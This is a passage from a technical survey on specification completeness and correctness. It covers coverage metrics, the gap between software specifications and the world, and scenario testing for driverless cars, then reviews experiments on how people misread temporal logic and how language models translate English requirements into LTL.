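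A tool can also measure coverage from the proof. Chockler and colleagues mention a simple version, in which FormalCheck records the variables and values it never used while checking. A more thorough method treats the model as a list of statements and removes them one at a time for as long as the proof still works. Suppose the drone's model states that the controller starts a descent as soon as the battery is low, that a descent takes at most 45 seconds, and that the motors stop on touchdown. R1 follows from the two statements about the descent, so the tool can discard the one about the motors, which means R1 doesn't cover it.

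Removing a statement leaves that part of the system free to do anything. If the proof still succeeds, no change to that part can violate the requirement, whereas a flip tests only one change. However, a formula can have several proofs. If the drone also had a parachute that brought it down within 60 seconds, either the parachute or the controlled descent alone would be enough to prove R1, so neither would be indispensable. Counting a statement as covered when some proof needs it will therefore give a higher percentage than counting it only when every proof does.

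### A percentage for an aeroplane's landing requirements

*Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems* (Barnat, Bauch and colleagues, 2015) measures coverage before any system model exists. The method needs three lists of LTL formulas: assumptions about the environment, required behaviour and forbidden behaviour. The assumptions define which behaviour is sensible, and the method estimates how much of the sensible behaviour the other two lists describe.

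To do so, it turns the assumptions into an automaton, a graph whose edges carry conditions such as "the speed is at most 200 mph". Since the traces are infinite, it considers only paths that pass through no node more than twice. For each of these, it finds the most similar path in a second automaton, built from the required and forbidden behaviour. A step scores zero if the conditions on the two paths contradict each other. Otherwise, its score is the share of the second path's conditions that also appear on the first. For example, a step scores one half if the second path has the conditions "on the ground" and "landing" but the first has only "on the ground". Coverage is the average score over steps and paths.

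A requirements engineer wrote 13 formulas about an aeroplane's flight and landing. Consistency and redundancy checks removed four of them, including a requirement about eventually decommissioning the plane. The remaining nine scored 0%. The software then generated simple random formulas from the same five basic statements and, in each round, selected the one that raised the score most. The researchers later repeated the experiment with a different program for turning formulas into automata.

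| Formula added | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| The plane never lands (forbidden) | 9.1% | 12.9% |
| At some point the plane flies faster than 200 mph and is not landing (required) | 39.4% | 35.0% |
| Eventually, landing does not begin until the plane is on the ground or has slowed to 200 mph (required) | 54.9% | 61.1% |

After that, even the best candidates hardly raised the score, and the engineer stopped.

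The suggestions look more useful than the percentages. The first one drew attention to a missing requirement that the plane must land. It is unclear what 54.9% is a percentage of. The score depends on which program builds the automata, although both programs led to the same three formulas in the same order. One of the assumptions is already that the plane will eventually land, so none of the sensible behaviours is a flight that never lands. A formula about such flights would have added nothing to a count of whole behaviours. It presumably gained its 9.1 points because the score counts single matching steps, and a plane that will land later is also "not landing" for much of its flight.

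Barnat and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of the total coverage their score approximates, and that computing it exactly would be impractical. They checked requirements from the aerospace company Honeywell for consistency and redundancy but not for coverage, which would have required writing a new set with the assumptions listed separately.

### From the specification to the world

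In *Ontological Analysis*, Ladkin (2005) states the general problem as two questions: have you thought of everything, and if so, how do you know? He notes that the answer can sometimes be proved, for instance when the question is whether a formal design fulfils its technical specification. Such a proof does not show that the specification itself is adequate.

Zave and Jackson's view that requirements are about the world helps to show where the proof stops, because software has only limited contact with the world. R1 concerns a battery and the ground, but the drone's software reads a voltage and sends commands to motors. What the engineers can demand of the software itself is something like this:

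S: Whenever the voltage has been below 14.2 volts for ten seconds, the software commands a landing within one second.

R1 doesn't follow from S. The engineers need two further statements, which are true or false whatever the software does:

K1: Whenever the battery is low, at some moment within the next 12 seconds the voltage has been below 14.2 volts for 10 seconds.

K2: After a landing command, the drone is on the ground within 45 seconds.

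Together they give 12 + 1 + 45 = 58 seconds, which is within the limit. The requirement follows from the specification together with knowledge about the world, written S, K ⊢ R. Whether the drone meets the requirement therefore depends on that knowledge being correct. With these invented numbers, a headwind that stretches the descent to 50 seconds raises the total to 63, and the drone breaks R1 even though its software satisfies S.

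SCR makes a similar separation. Engineers use one relation, NAT, to record the constraints that physics and the environment impose, and another, REQ, to record what the system must achieve. They describe the sensors and output devices separately from both.

On this view, a specification is complete when S and K are enough to derive R. A theorem prover can check this derivation, but not whether K is true or whether R contains everything people want.

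A coverage check is limited by the specification's vocabulary. The signals *low*, *pad* and *landed* give eight possible states. If *pad* means that no other drone is in the way, an empty pad and a pad with a child standing on it are the same state. Every formula has the same truth value in both, every table gives the same response, and no signal can be flipped to change one into the other. A tool that checks all eight states can correctly report 100% coverage. Adding a signal *person* gives sixteen states, and the engineers have to repeat the checks. No proof in the old vocabulary could have shown that *person* was needed, because none of the original signals can represent the child.

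Leveson considers absolute completeness probably unattainable for most specifications, because "the only truly complete specification of something would be the thing itself". She proposes aiming for sufficient completeness, which means that the specification separates acceptable implementations from unacceptable ones in the respects that designers and customers care about. For safety, engineers can derive those respects from a hazard analysis. The specification's completeness then depends on that analysis, and Ladkin holds that engineers cannot answer his questions with common hazard analysis methods either. These methods include HAZOP, which works through possible deviations from the intended design, and FMEA, which works through the ways each component can fail.

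An incomplete list may even make things worse. Leveson cites psychological experiments in which people given an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people given none, because they treated it as the whole truth. In one, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff left branches out of fault-tree diagrams, which show how a failure can come about. Experts, who could be expected to know the missing information, failed to use it just as novices did. If the same holds for specifications, a list of requirements with a high coverage score could discourage people from looking for what it omits.

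### Scenario counts for driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars can't list everything that may happen on a road, so they begin by restricting where and when the car drives. An operational design domain states the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. Logically it is an assumption, like A in the drone's game, and the guarantees hold only inside it. Narrowing the domain leaves fewer situations to cover. But the people who define it also have to choose the terms that describe it, and a domain defined by road type, weather and speed still includes situations those terms don't describe, such as a sofa that has fallen off a lorry.

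ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, deals with much of the remainder under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers harm from a car in which nothing has broken, including harm caused by insufficient specifications. Developers sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can redesign the car or restrict its use to address known hazardous scenarios. They search for unknown ones with road driving, simulation and analysis, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. This claim is more modest than completeness, and it needs evidence about how much remains unknown.

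The number of scenarios tested is weak evidence that a specification covers every behaviour. Suppose a developer describes a car cutting in ahead with ten quantities, such as the speeds, the gap and the friction of the road, and allows ten values for each. That makes ten billion scenarios, of which a million simulations cover 0.01%. Even if the developer could run all ten billion and report 100% coverage, dividing each quantity into twenty values instead of ten would give 1,024 times as many scenarios, and the same tests would cover less than 0.1% of them.

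A system can fail at parameter values that lie between the tested ones. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous vehicle with three individually simple functions. A planner produced a path, a safety system braked hard if the vehicle strayed from the path near an obstacle, and a steering controller limited how fast the wheels could turn at low speed. When the vehicle had to make a tight turn into traffic while facing a concrete barrier, it couldn't steer sharply enough and drifted towards the barrier. The safety system then slowed it down, which tightened the steering limit further, and the vehicle could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Later analysis traced the problem to parameters that were poorly suited to the geometry of the planned paths. A test with a slightly wider turn could have passed, and the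 scenario would have counted as covered in a catalogue with one entry for "merging beside a barrier".

Scenario counts are more informative when the scenarios are a random sample of the driving the car will do. If 30,000 independent samples produce no failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, using the rule of thumb of three divided by the number of trials. A million variations on the same cut-in don't support such a conclusion, because they aren't a random sample of that driving.

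A random sample can even be used to estimate how often encounters will be of a kind missing from the catalogue. I. J. Good developed a method for this from an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next observation is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If 100,000 recorded encounters include 200 kinds that appeared only once, about one future encounter in 500 will be of a new kind. The estimate assumes that traffic stays the same, and it depends on how the developer sorts encounters into kinds. It also doesn't show which of the new kinds will be dangerous.

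## Experiments on how well people read and write formal specifications

Every check described so far leaves some work to people. Somebody has to read R1 and decide whether it matches what the drone's owner wanted, and somebody has to write R3 once the hop is discovered. Few experiments have tested how well people do these tasks, and in most of them people did poorly.

### Short formulas about coloured lights

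In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) used three tasks to study what people misunderstand about LTL. In the first, people translated a formula into English, as reviewers of a specification do. In the second, they wrote a formula for an English sentence. In the third, they judged whether a given trace satisfied a formula.

The study ran in four rounds over two years. In 2020, 90 students on a logic course at a US university wrote translation questions for one another and answered them, which showed where people went wrong. Greenman and colleagues turned the most revealing questions into a survey and added the trace task. They gave the survey to 57 students on the next year's course, and nine questions from it to each of 29 researchers who had encountered LTL before, most of them in formal methods. Finally, 11 students answered a version of the survey while explaining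 their reasoning aloud. The formulas were short, and most described a panel with a red, a green and a blue light.

| Wrong answers | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English to formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

For the traces, the paper gives counts of misconceptions instead of an error rate. The counts add up to about one in eight of the 57 students' answers and 4 of the researchers' 116 answers.

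In each of these rounds, people made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. Part of the gap may come from how the study measured the two tasks. Someone who translates "red U green" as "red is on until green is on" may pass the reading question without knowing what U means. In the writing task, the English was sometimes ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on now or later, or that it switches from off to on. The 57 students wrote 18 formulas that were correct for a meaning the study had not intended, but these were only about 6% of the formulas they wrote. The two tasks also used different questions, and one set may have been harder.

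Even so, a writer has to make choices that have already been made for a reader, such as which operator to use, how much of the formula it applies to, and when it starts to apply. Most of the mistakes were in these choices.

### The main misconceptions

The commonest mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose the drone's engineer writes

low → F[0,60] landed

instead of G(low → F[0,60] landed). Without the G, the formula applies only at the first moment of the trace. The drone takes off with a full battery, so *low* is false at that moment and the if-statement is true. Nothing the drone does afterwards can violate the formula, even if it hovers until the battery dies. English may encourage this mistake, because a rule such as "if the battery is low, the drone lands" is understood to apply all the time without anyone saying so.

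Students had the most trouble reading the operator U. Half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, overlooked that its right side must eventually become true. They would conclude that a drone circling forever above full pads satisfies ¬landed U pad, but it violates the formula. Others believed that the left side must become false when the right side becomes true. They would expect the drone to land as soon as a pad is free, but the formula allows it to keep flying.

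Some people expected F to apply to the first opportunity. For example, an engineer who wants to rule out the hopping drone might write F G landed, "eventually the drone is on the ground for good", believing that this makes the first touchdown the last. But the formula allows any number of hops before the final landing. Fifteen students and two formal methods researchers made this kind of mistake when writing formulas, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

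Other formulas had the right condition at the wrong step. A few people wrote "x and y" when they meant "x and then y", although in LTL both sides of an "and" apply at the same step. Some students assumed that a light keeps its state unless the formula specifies a change, but in LTL anything the formula leaves open may change at every step.

To check that they labelled mistakes consistently, two of the researchers classified 28 formulas independently and agreed almost completely. This doesn't rule out mistakes they shared, and the paper seems to contain one. It describes (G red) U ¬red, a formula that students wrote, as unsatisfiable. But under the paper's definition of U, the left side never has to be true if the right side is true at the first moment, so any trace that begins with the red light off satisfies the formula.

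### Judging whether a specification is good enough

A reviewer of the drone's specification must understand each formula and also judge whether every drone that obeys R1 and R2 does what the owner wants. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this judgment in 62 people, some of them volunteers from the general public and others recruited from formal methods research groups.

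The participants saw a map of a simple game of capture the flag. A blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home without meeting any red players, who never moved. Participants also saw an STL specification that limited where the blue team could be and when. They had to decide whether every plan that meets the specification wins, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers.

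On average, people got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants tended to make the more dangerous mistake, which is approving a faulty specification. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the drone example, someone doing this would imagine a flight that lands on time and stays down, and then approve R1. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace answers from Greenman's study. In one round, people who saw a trace that violated the formula were not significantly more often right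 than wrong about it.

Scores correlated only weakly with familiarity with formal methods (0.28), and they varied a good deal among the 13 people who rated themselves familiar. These 13 were very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The others were slightly less confident in their wrong answers, but the difference was too small to be of practical use.

Each specification appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so difficulty with the symbols can't fully explain their errors. Longer or more deeply nested specifications didn't produce significantly more errors either, but all the specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

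Earlier studies of Z, a specification language based on set theory, had similar results. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) asked whether people make the same reasoning errors with formal specifications as with ordinary language. According to Siu and colleagues, he found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday shortcuts, particularly when a specification referred to things in the real world. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a specification course recognised Z's symbols 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

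These findings conflict with researchers' frequent claim that people can easily interpret temporal logic. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim. Three cited supporting work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse having precise semantics with being interpretable to humans.

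### Does it help to show one's work?

The same laboratory then tried a remedy from education research. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, recruited 55 people for a similar game and divided most of them into three groups. The first group only judged the specifications. The second had to draw routes on the map before answering. A "valid" answer required three routes that obeyed the specification and won, and an "invalid" answer required one that obeyed it and lost. The third group did the same with feedback from a runtime monitor, which rejected any route that broke the specification.

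| Group | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judging only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are not statistically significant. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, and the figures do not show an improvement on the 45% in the first experiment. The figures also leave out eight people who gave up on the task.

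The study had only about 14 people left in each group, and individual scores varied by around 15 points, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of ten points. It also lasted a single session, whereas much of the evidence for this teaching method comes from courses that run for a semester or more.

The routes suggest why drawing them didn't help more. In the group without feedback, 34% of routes broke the specification that they were supposed to obey, so many people had misunderstood the rules. But when a specification was invalid, the people who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn routes that did obey it. They had found winning routes and concluded that the specification was sound, when a single losing route that obeyed it would have shown that it wasn't. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, much as a model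 checker searches for a violation.

The bias towards accepting a specification did not clearly recur. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications. Familiarity with formal methods made no significant difference either, but only seven participants rated their familiarity above the middle of the scale.

### Changing the notation, the tools and the way of working

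Some mistakes come from the notation. Greenman's 57 students used a language called Electrum, in which the operator X was written "after". Several students used it to connect two events, as in English. Electrum accepted the result because it treated a space between two terms as "and", which gave the formula an unintended meaning. When Greenman and colleagues reported this, the board responsible for the related language Alloy agreed to stop treating spaces as "and", which turns the mistake into a syntax error. The next course called the operator "next_state", which seemed to work better.

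Simpler formulas are also easier to understand. In an experiment by Maoz and Shevrin, summarised by Chechik and colleagues, 181 people answered questions about 59 Boolean formulas, the parts of a specification that don't mention time. Removing negations and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that helped most. Maoz and Shevrin then wrote an algorithm that rewrites formulas into more readable forms with the same meaning, and a second experiment with 57 people gave strong evidence that the rewriting helped. For example, R2 could be written as G ¬(landed ∧ ¬pad) or, without the two negations, as G(landed → pad). *Understanding Logical Expressions with Negations* reports that 205 professional developers generally took longer over expressions in program code when they contained more negations, so the difficulty isn't confined to students.

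These results are consistent with the finding that format made no difference in capture the flag. A clearer formula helps a reader see what it means, but the reader still has to think of a plan that obeys the formula and loses the game.

Tools can supply examples of such behaviour, but examples don't always help. Alcino Cunha and his colleagues studied students learning Alloy with a web tool that draws a counterexample when a specification is wrong, and compared this with other kinds of hint. No hint affected what the students retained, and only pointing to the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. This is a concern for model checking too, where the engineer usually gets only a counterexample. Another tool, STL Debugger, plots example signals for a formula so that the writer can compare them with the intended meaning. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502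 Critical Scenarios* (2024) reports that this did help, even for people with a background in logic, but this is one project's account of its own work.

Few experiments have tested other remedies on people. Maoz points out that LTL specification patterns, which are templates for common requirements, exist partly because LTL is difficult, but that very little research shows whether engineers can learn or use them effectively.

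The order in which people write a specification may also matter. Maoz, Ringert and Ma'ayan had participants write specifications for automatic synthesis either in modules or a little at a time. They studied usage logs and participants' messages with the research team, and asked independent experts to review the results. Working in modules made planning easier and debugging faster, and led to fewer unrealizable specifications. Adding a little at a time felt more natural and made it easier to check that the specification matched what people wanted. Modules thus helped mostly with problems that a solver can detect, which don't include a mismatch with what people wanted. This was an exploratory case study, so the pattern needs confirmation.

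### Human review as a safeguard

The error rates above are not estimates for professional engineers reviewing a real drone. Three of Greenman's four rounds used students from one course with one instructor, and many of the people who played capture the flag had no training in logic. These participants judged invented tasks in a single sitting, whereas engineers know their system, have more time, and may notice at once that a battery rule has to apply throughout the flight. But Vinter's results suggest that familiar subject matter can lead people to rely on what usually happens instead of what the formula allows.

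Engineers also have tools that can catch some misunderstandings. If the drone's model always starts with a full battery, a check for vacuous passes will report that R1 without its G never requires anything. But Greenman and colleagues note that if a person makes the same mistake in both the formula and the system, no counterexample appears.

Review by colleagues could also catch faults, but none of these experiments measured how well a team reviews a specification together. If two reviewers each miss half of all faults and err independently, together they miss only a quarter. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because people who misread U tend to misread it in the same way. Adding a reviewer with the same training may therefore help less than this calculation suggests, including when people review formulas written by language models. Hurley and colleagues propose testing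 lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, who are used to looking for behaviour that obeys a rule but defeats its purpose.

The experiments make it unsafe to treat one person's approval of a formula as strong evidence that it is right, even if that person is a confident expert. Greenman's study began after two of the researchers attended a talk on using LTL to plan robot movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it.

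## Experiments on translating English requirements with language models

Greenman's participants made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which suggests having a machine write the formulas while people only check them. Researchers have tried this with large language models, on material ranging from textbook sentences to satellite software requirements.

Attempts to automate this translation predate language models. *ARSENAL* (Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues, 2014) turns English requirements into formal models and logical formulas, then checks whether they are consistent and implementable. Its users have to specialise it to each field. Other tools, such as NASA's FRET, accept only a restricted form of English. *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) used language models and human annotators to produce 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas, and trained a translation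 model on them. It replaced the propositions with placeholders so that the model could learn the same logical pattern from sentences about different subjects, such as batteries and traffic lights. Most later work gives instructions to a general-purpose model instead of training one.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose the drone's owner writes, "When the battery gets low, the drone must land within a minute." Turning this into R1 takes four steps.

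The translator first identifies the propositions, here *low* and *landed*, and has to choose whether "land" means touching down or being on the ground. The translator then settles scope and timing. The rule applies throughout the flight, although the sentence doesn't contain the word "always", and "within a minute" has to be counted from a particular moment. Next, the translator builds the formula, where a misplaced bracket can change the meaning. For example, (G low) → F[0,60] landed requires a landing only if the battery is low forever. Finally, the translator checks the result. A parser can confirm that the formula is well formed and a solver that it is satisfiable, but the owner has to judge whether it matches what they meant.

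Sometimes a requirement doesn't contain enough information to be translated on its own. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, give the example of a satellite that must rotate at less than 0.15 degrees per second on every axis for 44.8 seconds. In the software, this whole phrase corresponds to a condition on one timer variable, dwCount. A translator can learn this only from an interface table elsewhere in the document.

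### Dividing the work between models, rules and people

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) lets people correct a translation piece by piece. The tool prompts the model to pair each phrase of the sentence with a fragment of logic before writing the whole formula. For the drone, one pair might be "within a minute" and F[0,60]. The user can edit, add or delete pairs, and the tool includes the corrected pairs in its next prompt. It also runs the model several times, shows the most frequent answer with its share of all the answers as a confidence score, and lists the alternatives in a menu.

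One test sentence was "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps." The expert who wrote it meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), which requires b in the same step as a or one step later. The tool produced G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. Editing a single pair corrected the translation. Another reader might take the sentence to mean that b must hold at both of the next two steps.

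Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, started from an observation about where models fail. They asked GPT-4o to translate 112 spacecraft requirements without any further help. It found 98.5% of the propositions but produced a correct formula for only 49 requirements. Their system, Req2LTL, therefore uses the model only to take the sentence apart, and an ordinary program puts the formula together. In between is a tree of scopes ("always", "eventually" or an operating mode), relations ("and", "if … then", "until") and propositions. For the sentence "In delivery mode, if the battery is low, the drone eventually lands", it would proceed as follows:

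1. Separate the overall scope, "in delivery mode", from the rest of the sentence.
2. Put G at the root of the tree and make the mode a condition, which gives G(delivery → …).
3. Look for a temporal operator that applies to the whole of the remaining clause. There is none here.
4. Split the clause at its main connective, "if … then", into "the battery is low" and "the drone eventually lands".
5. Check whether each part is a single proposition. The second part still contains "eventually", so go back to step 3 and extract F.
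6. Rewrite each proposition in a standard form that names the component, the variable, the comparison and the value.

A program then checks that every operator has the right number of parts and converts the tree by fixed rules into G(delivery → (low → F landed)). The result is always well-formed, but it will be the wrong formula if the model has put "eventually" on the wrong branch. Engineers can inspect the tree as a diagram before the conversion, though Ma and colleagues switched this option off for their tests.

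The third system, LTLGuard, is for organisations that can't send confidential requirements to an outside company. It uses models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on local machines, and compensates for their weakness in four ways. It adds similar examples from a store of 137 translated sentences to the prompt. A filter blocks any symbol that would break the grammar of LTL as the model writes. A parser returns remaining errors to the model for correction. Finally, a satisfiability solver checks all the translated requirements together and reports an unsatisfiable core if they conflict.

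The developers tested different combinations of these aids on 70 sentences. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest of their models, translated 68.5% correctly on its own. Adding the grammar to its instructions halved this to 34.2%. With the filter as well, 97% of the formulas were well formed but only 50% were correct, so good grammar was a poor guide to correct meaning. The retrieved examples raised accuracy to about 76%, and the best combination reached 78.6%.

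The solver can reveal some translation errors, as *LTLGuard* shows with three requirements: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model translated the second as G ¬request, which means "there are never any requests". The solver found that this conflicts with the third requirement, which exposed the mistake. However, these requirements contradict each other even when translated correctly, so an engineer has to read the formulas to find out whether the conflict comes from the requirements or the translation. The solver also cannot detect a mistranslation that causes no conflict.

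### Ways to score a translation

The simplest rule counts a formula as correct if it matches a reference formula character by character. This is too strict, since formulas that look different, like the two versions of R2, can have the same meaning. A better test is whether the two formulas are logically equivalent, meaning that no trace satisfies one and violates the other. A solver can check this.

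Some researchers also report BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 that measures how many short sequences of symbols two texts share. A wrong formula can score high, because changing a single symbol from F to G almost completely changes the meaning. On the spacecraft requirements, GPT-4o's unaided translations scored 0.76, although fewer than half were correct.

Models give different answers on different attempts, which is the reason for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has produced n formulas for a requirement and c of them are correct, the usual estimate is

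pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen formulas are wrong. Suppose a model translates the owner's sentence five times and gets it right three times. Then pass@1 is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. With only two wrong formulas, any three must include a correct one, so pass@3 is 1.

The engineer who receives those three formulas still has to recognise the correct one. If she chooses at random, her chance of success is 0.6 again. For this reason, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, consider pass@1 the most relevant figure for industry.

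### Results on academic and industrial sentences

| System and model | Test set | Counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| nl2spec with Codex, first attempt | 36 sentences chosen to be hard | The expert's intended meaning | 44.4% |
| nl2spec with Codex, after editing | The same 36 | The same | 86.1% |
| LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B | The same 36 | The same | 75.0% |
| LTLGuard, overlapping examples removed | The same 36 | The same | 50.0% |
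| Req2LTL with GPT-4o | Three academic sets | Identical to the reference | 94.5–96.7% |
| Req2LTL with GPT-4o | 112 spacecraft requirements | Two experts agree that it matches | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | The same 112 | The same | 43.8% |

The 86.1% for nl2spec reflects how easily someone who knows the right answer can correct a formula, because Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves and had the experts' formulas for comparison. A user who is unsure of the meaning might do worse. LTLGuard's 75.0% depends heavily on its store of examples, which contained close matches for 15 of the 36 sentences. Without them, accuracy fell to 50.0%, or 63.9% if other plausible readings also counted.

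Req2LTL scored about 95% on the academic sets and 88.4% on the spacecraft requirements, but the scoring rules differed. The academic sets required an identical formula, while the experts judging the spacecraft requirements could accept an equivalent one, so the spacecraft requirements may be harder than the seven-point gap suggests. The spacecraft requirements averaged 44 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 15 in the academic sets, and 63% had at least two layers of nested logic, compared with 10%. The academic sets also do little to separate good systems from weaker ones. A version of Chen's NL2TL scored about 96% on them, about the same as Req2LTL, but only 65.2% on the spacecraft requirements.

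Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within five seconds, because they considered LTL unable to express them. They would have left out R1 for the same reason.

The group's 2026 system adds a dictionary built from interface tables and checked by aerospace engineers. On 79 requirements for software that points a satellite at the Sun, the system produced 67 correct formulas with GPT-4o, compared with 53 without the dictionary. Three of the 79 were general summaries with nothing to formalise, but the system wrote formulas for them too. Ma and colleagues note that a complete aerospace system often has more than 1,000 requirements. At the 88% accuracy achieved on the 76 requirements that could be formalised, about 120 of every 1,000 formulas would be wrong.

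### Six models on ordinary requirements

These spacecraft tests used models that were already old by 2026. In a study from August 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models, most of them newer, on 15 unstructured requirements from seven public documents. Each model saw two worked examples and translated every requirement five times in separate sessions, producing 450 formulas in total. They judged the formulas by hand and accepted logically equivalent versions.

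| Model | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@5 | Pairs of attempts with the same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 50% |
| GPT 5-mini | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 43% |

GPT 5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by about one formula in 75, so their ranking means little. GPT 5.2 was also the least consistent model. Two of its attempts at the same requirement had the same structure only 37% of the time, partly because it wrote the same meaning in different ways. A confidence score based on votes, like the one in nl2spec, could therefore be low for a model that is usually right, unless the software first groups equivalent formulas.

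Newcomb and Ochoa had graded the requirements by difficulty in advance. Average pass@1 was 0.98 for the three easy requirements, 0.64 for the four medium, 0.75 for the five hard and 0.66 for the three very hard. Outside the easy group, the grades predicted very little about how well the models did. The researchers graded one long requirement with a clear trigger, response and stopping condition as hard, yet every model translated it correctly every time.

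The worst results came from short sentences about permission. One requirement allowed an operator to override an automatic setting except under two special conditions, and only 17% of the translations were correct. Many formulas allowed the override in normal conditions but did not forbid it in the special ones. The corresponding mistake with R2 would be G(pad → landed), which allows the drone to land on an occupied pad and requires it to be landed whenever a pad is free. Under another requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. Models tended to formalise only one half of this requirement, and 27% of the translations were correct.

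### Errors in the answer key

All these scores depend on people's judgement of the right answer, and two of the published examples raise doubts about that judgement. In one spacecraft requirement, an angle must be the weighted average of two modules' readings unless the system switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. GPT-4o wrote, in effect, "whenever both modules are in use and neither exception applies, the angle is the average". Ma and colleagues counted this as wrong. In their reference formula, the average holds *until* one of the exceptions occurs. The standard meaning of U, the "until" operator, requires one of them to occur eventually, so a spacecraft that always calculates the average correctly but never regains GPS or switches to a single module would violate the formula. The English doesn't require this, so the model's formula is arguably closer to it. Half of Greenman's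 students overlooked the same feature of U.

The other example comes from Newcomb and Ochoa, who counted every translation of their first requirement as correct. The one they print, by GPT 5.2, is (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. It has no G, so it constrains only the first two steps of a trace. Unless the requirement was only about start-up, the missing G is the most common writing mistake in Greenman's study, and Newcomb and Ochoa missed it when scoring.

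Two examples can't show how common such errors are, or whether they raise or lower the models' scores overall. But when systems score around 90%, a few mistakes in the references could account for much of the difference between the systems' scores.

### A translation that loses the deadline

Suppose a model turns the owner's sentence into

G(low → F landed).

The formula has the right propositions, condition and operators, and lacks only the 60-second limit. It is well formed, satisfiable and consistent with R2. Every drone that obeys R1 also obeys this formula, so tests on such a drone would all pass. But a drone could hover for ten minutes with a low battery without any monitor reporting a violation.

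Something similar happened with a real requirement, under which a navigation computer must switch immediately to its star tracker if it has had no satellite signal for more than 12.8 seconds in a certain mode. Ma and colleagues report that a text-only translator such as nl2spec reduces this to G((a ∧ b) → F c), which hides the 12.8 seconds behind a bare symbol and changes "immediately" to "eventually". Their own system found a timer variable in the interface table and wrote the condition as deTCount > 12.8, with no F before the response. This works in plain LTL because the software already counts the seconds, but it is only as reliable as that counter.

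An engineer who already has R1 can use a solver to find a trace that satisfies either R1 or the new formula but not both, and the solver will return the hovering drone. Without R1, she has to notice the missing number herself.

### Formalising as design

Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed objects to treating this work as translation. In a talk summarised by Chechik and colleagues, he argues that translation assumes the requirements already contain everything the formula needs. Often they don't, because nobody has made the decisions yet. For example, the owner's sentence doesn't specify which voltage counts as low, and an interface table can't supply that value until somebody has chosen it. On this view, engineers remove uncertainty step by step as they design the system and record the result in the formula.

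He gave people and several configurations of AI agents the same open-ended task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones, and compared how they moved from informal requirements to formal ones. The agents produced well-formed documents but had trouble preserving context, choosing a suitable level of abstraction and tracking what was still uncertain. He names three common failures, which the delivery drone can illustrate. Premature concretisation would be fixing *low* at 14.2 volts before anyone has studied the battery. A cascading semantic error would be a bad definition of *low* that spreads into every formula that uses it. Ontology drift would be using *landed* for "on the ground" in one formula and "on a pad" in another. He calls the results "specifictions" because they look like specifications but can't be used as specifications. The human designers used unwritten background knowledge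 and reformulated the problem repeatedly before they formalised anything.

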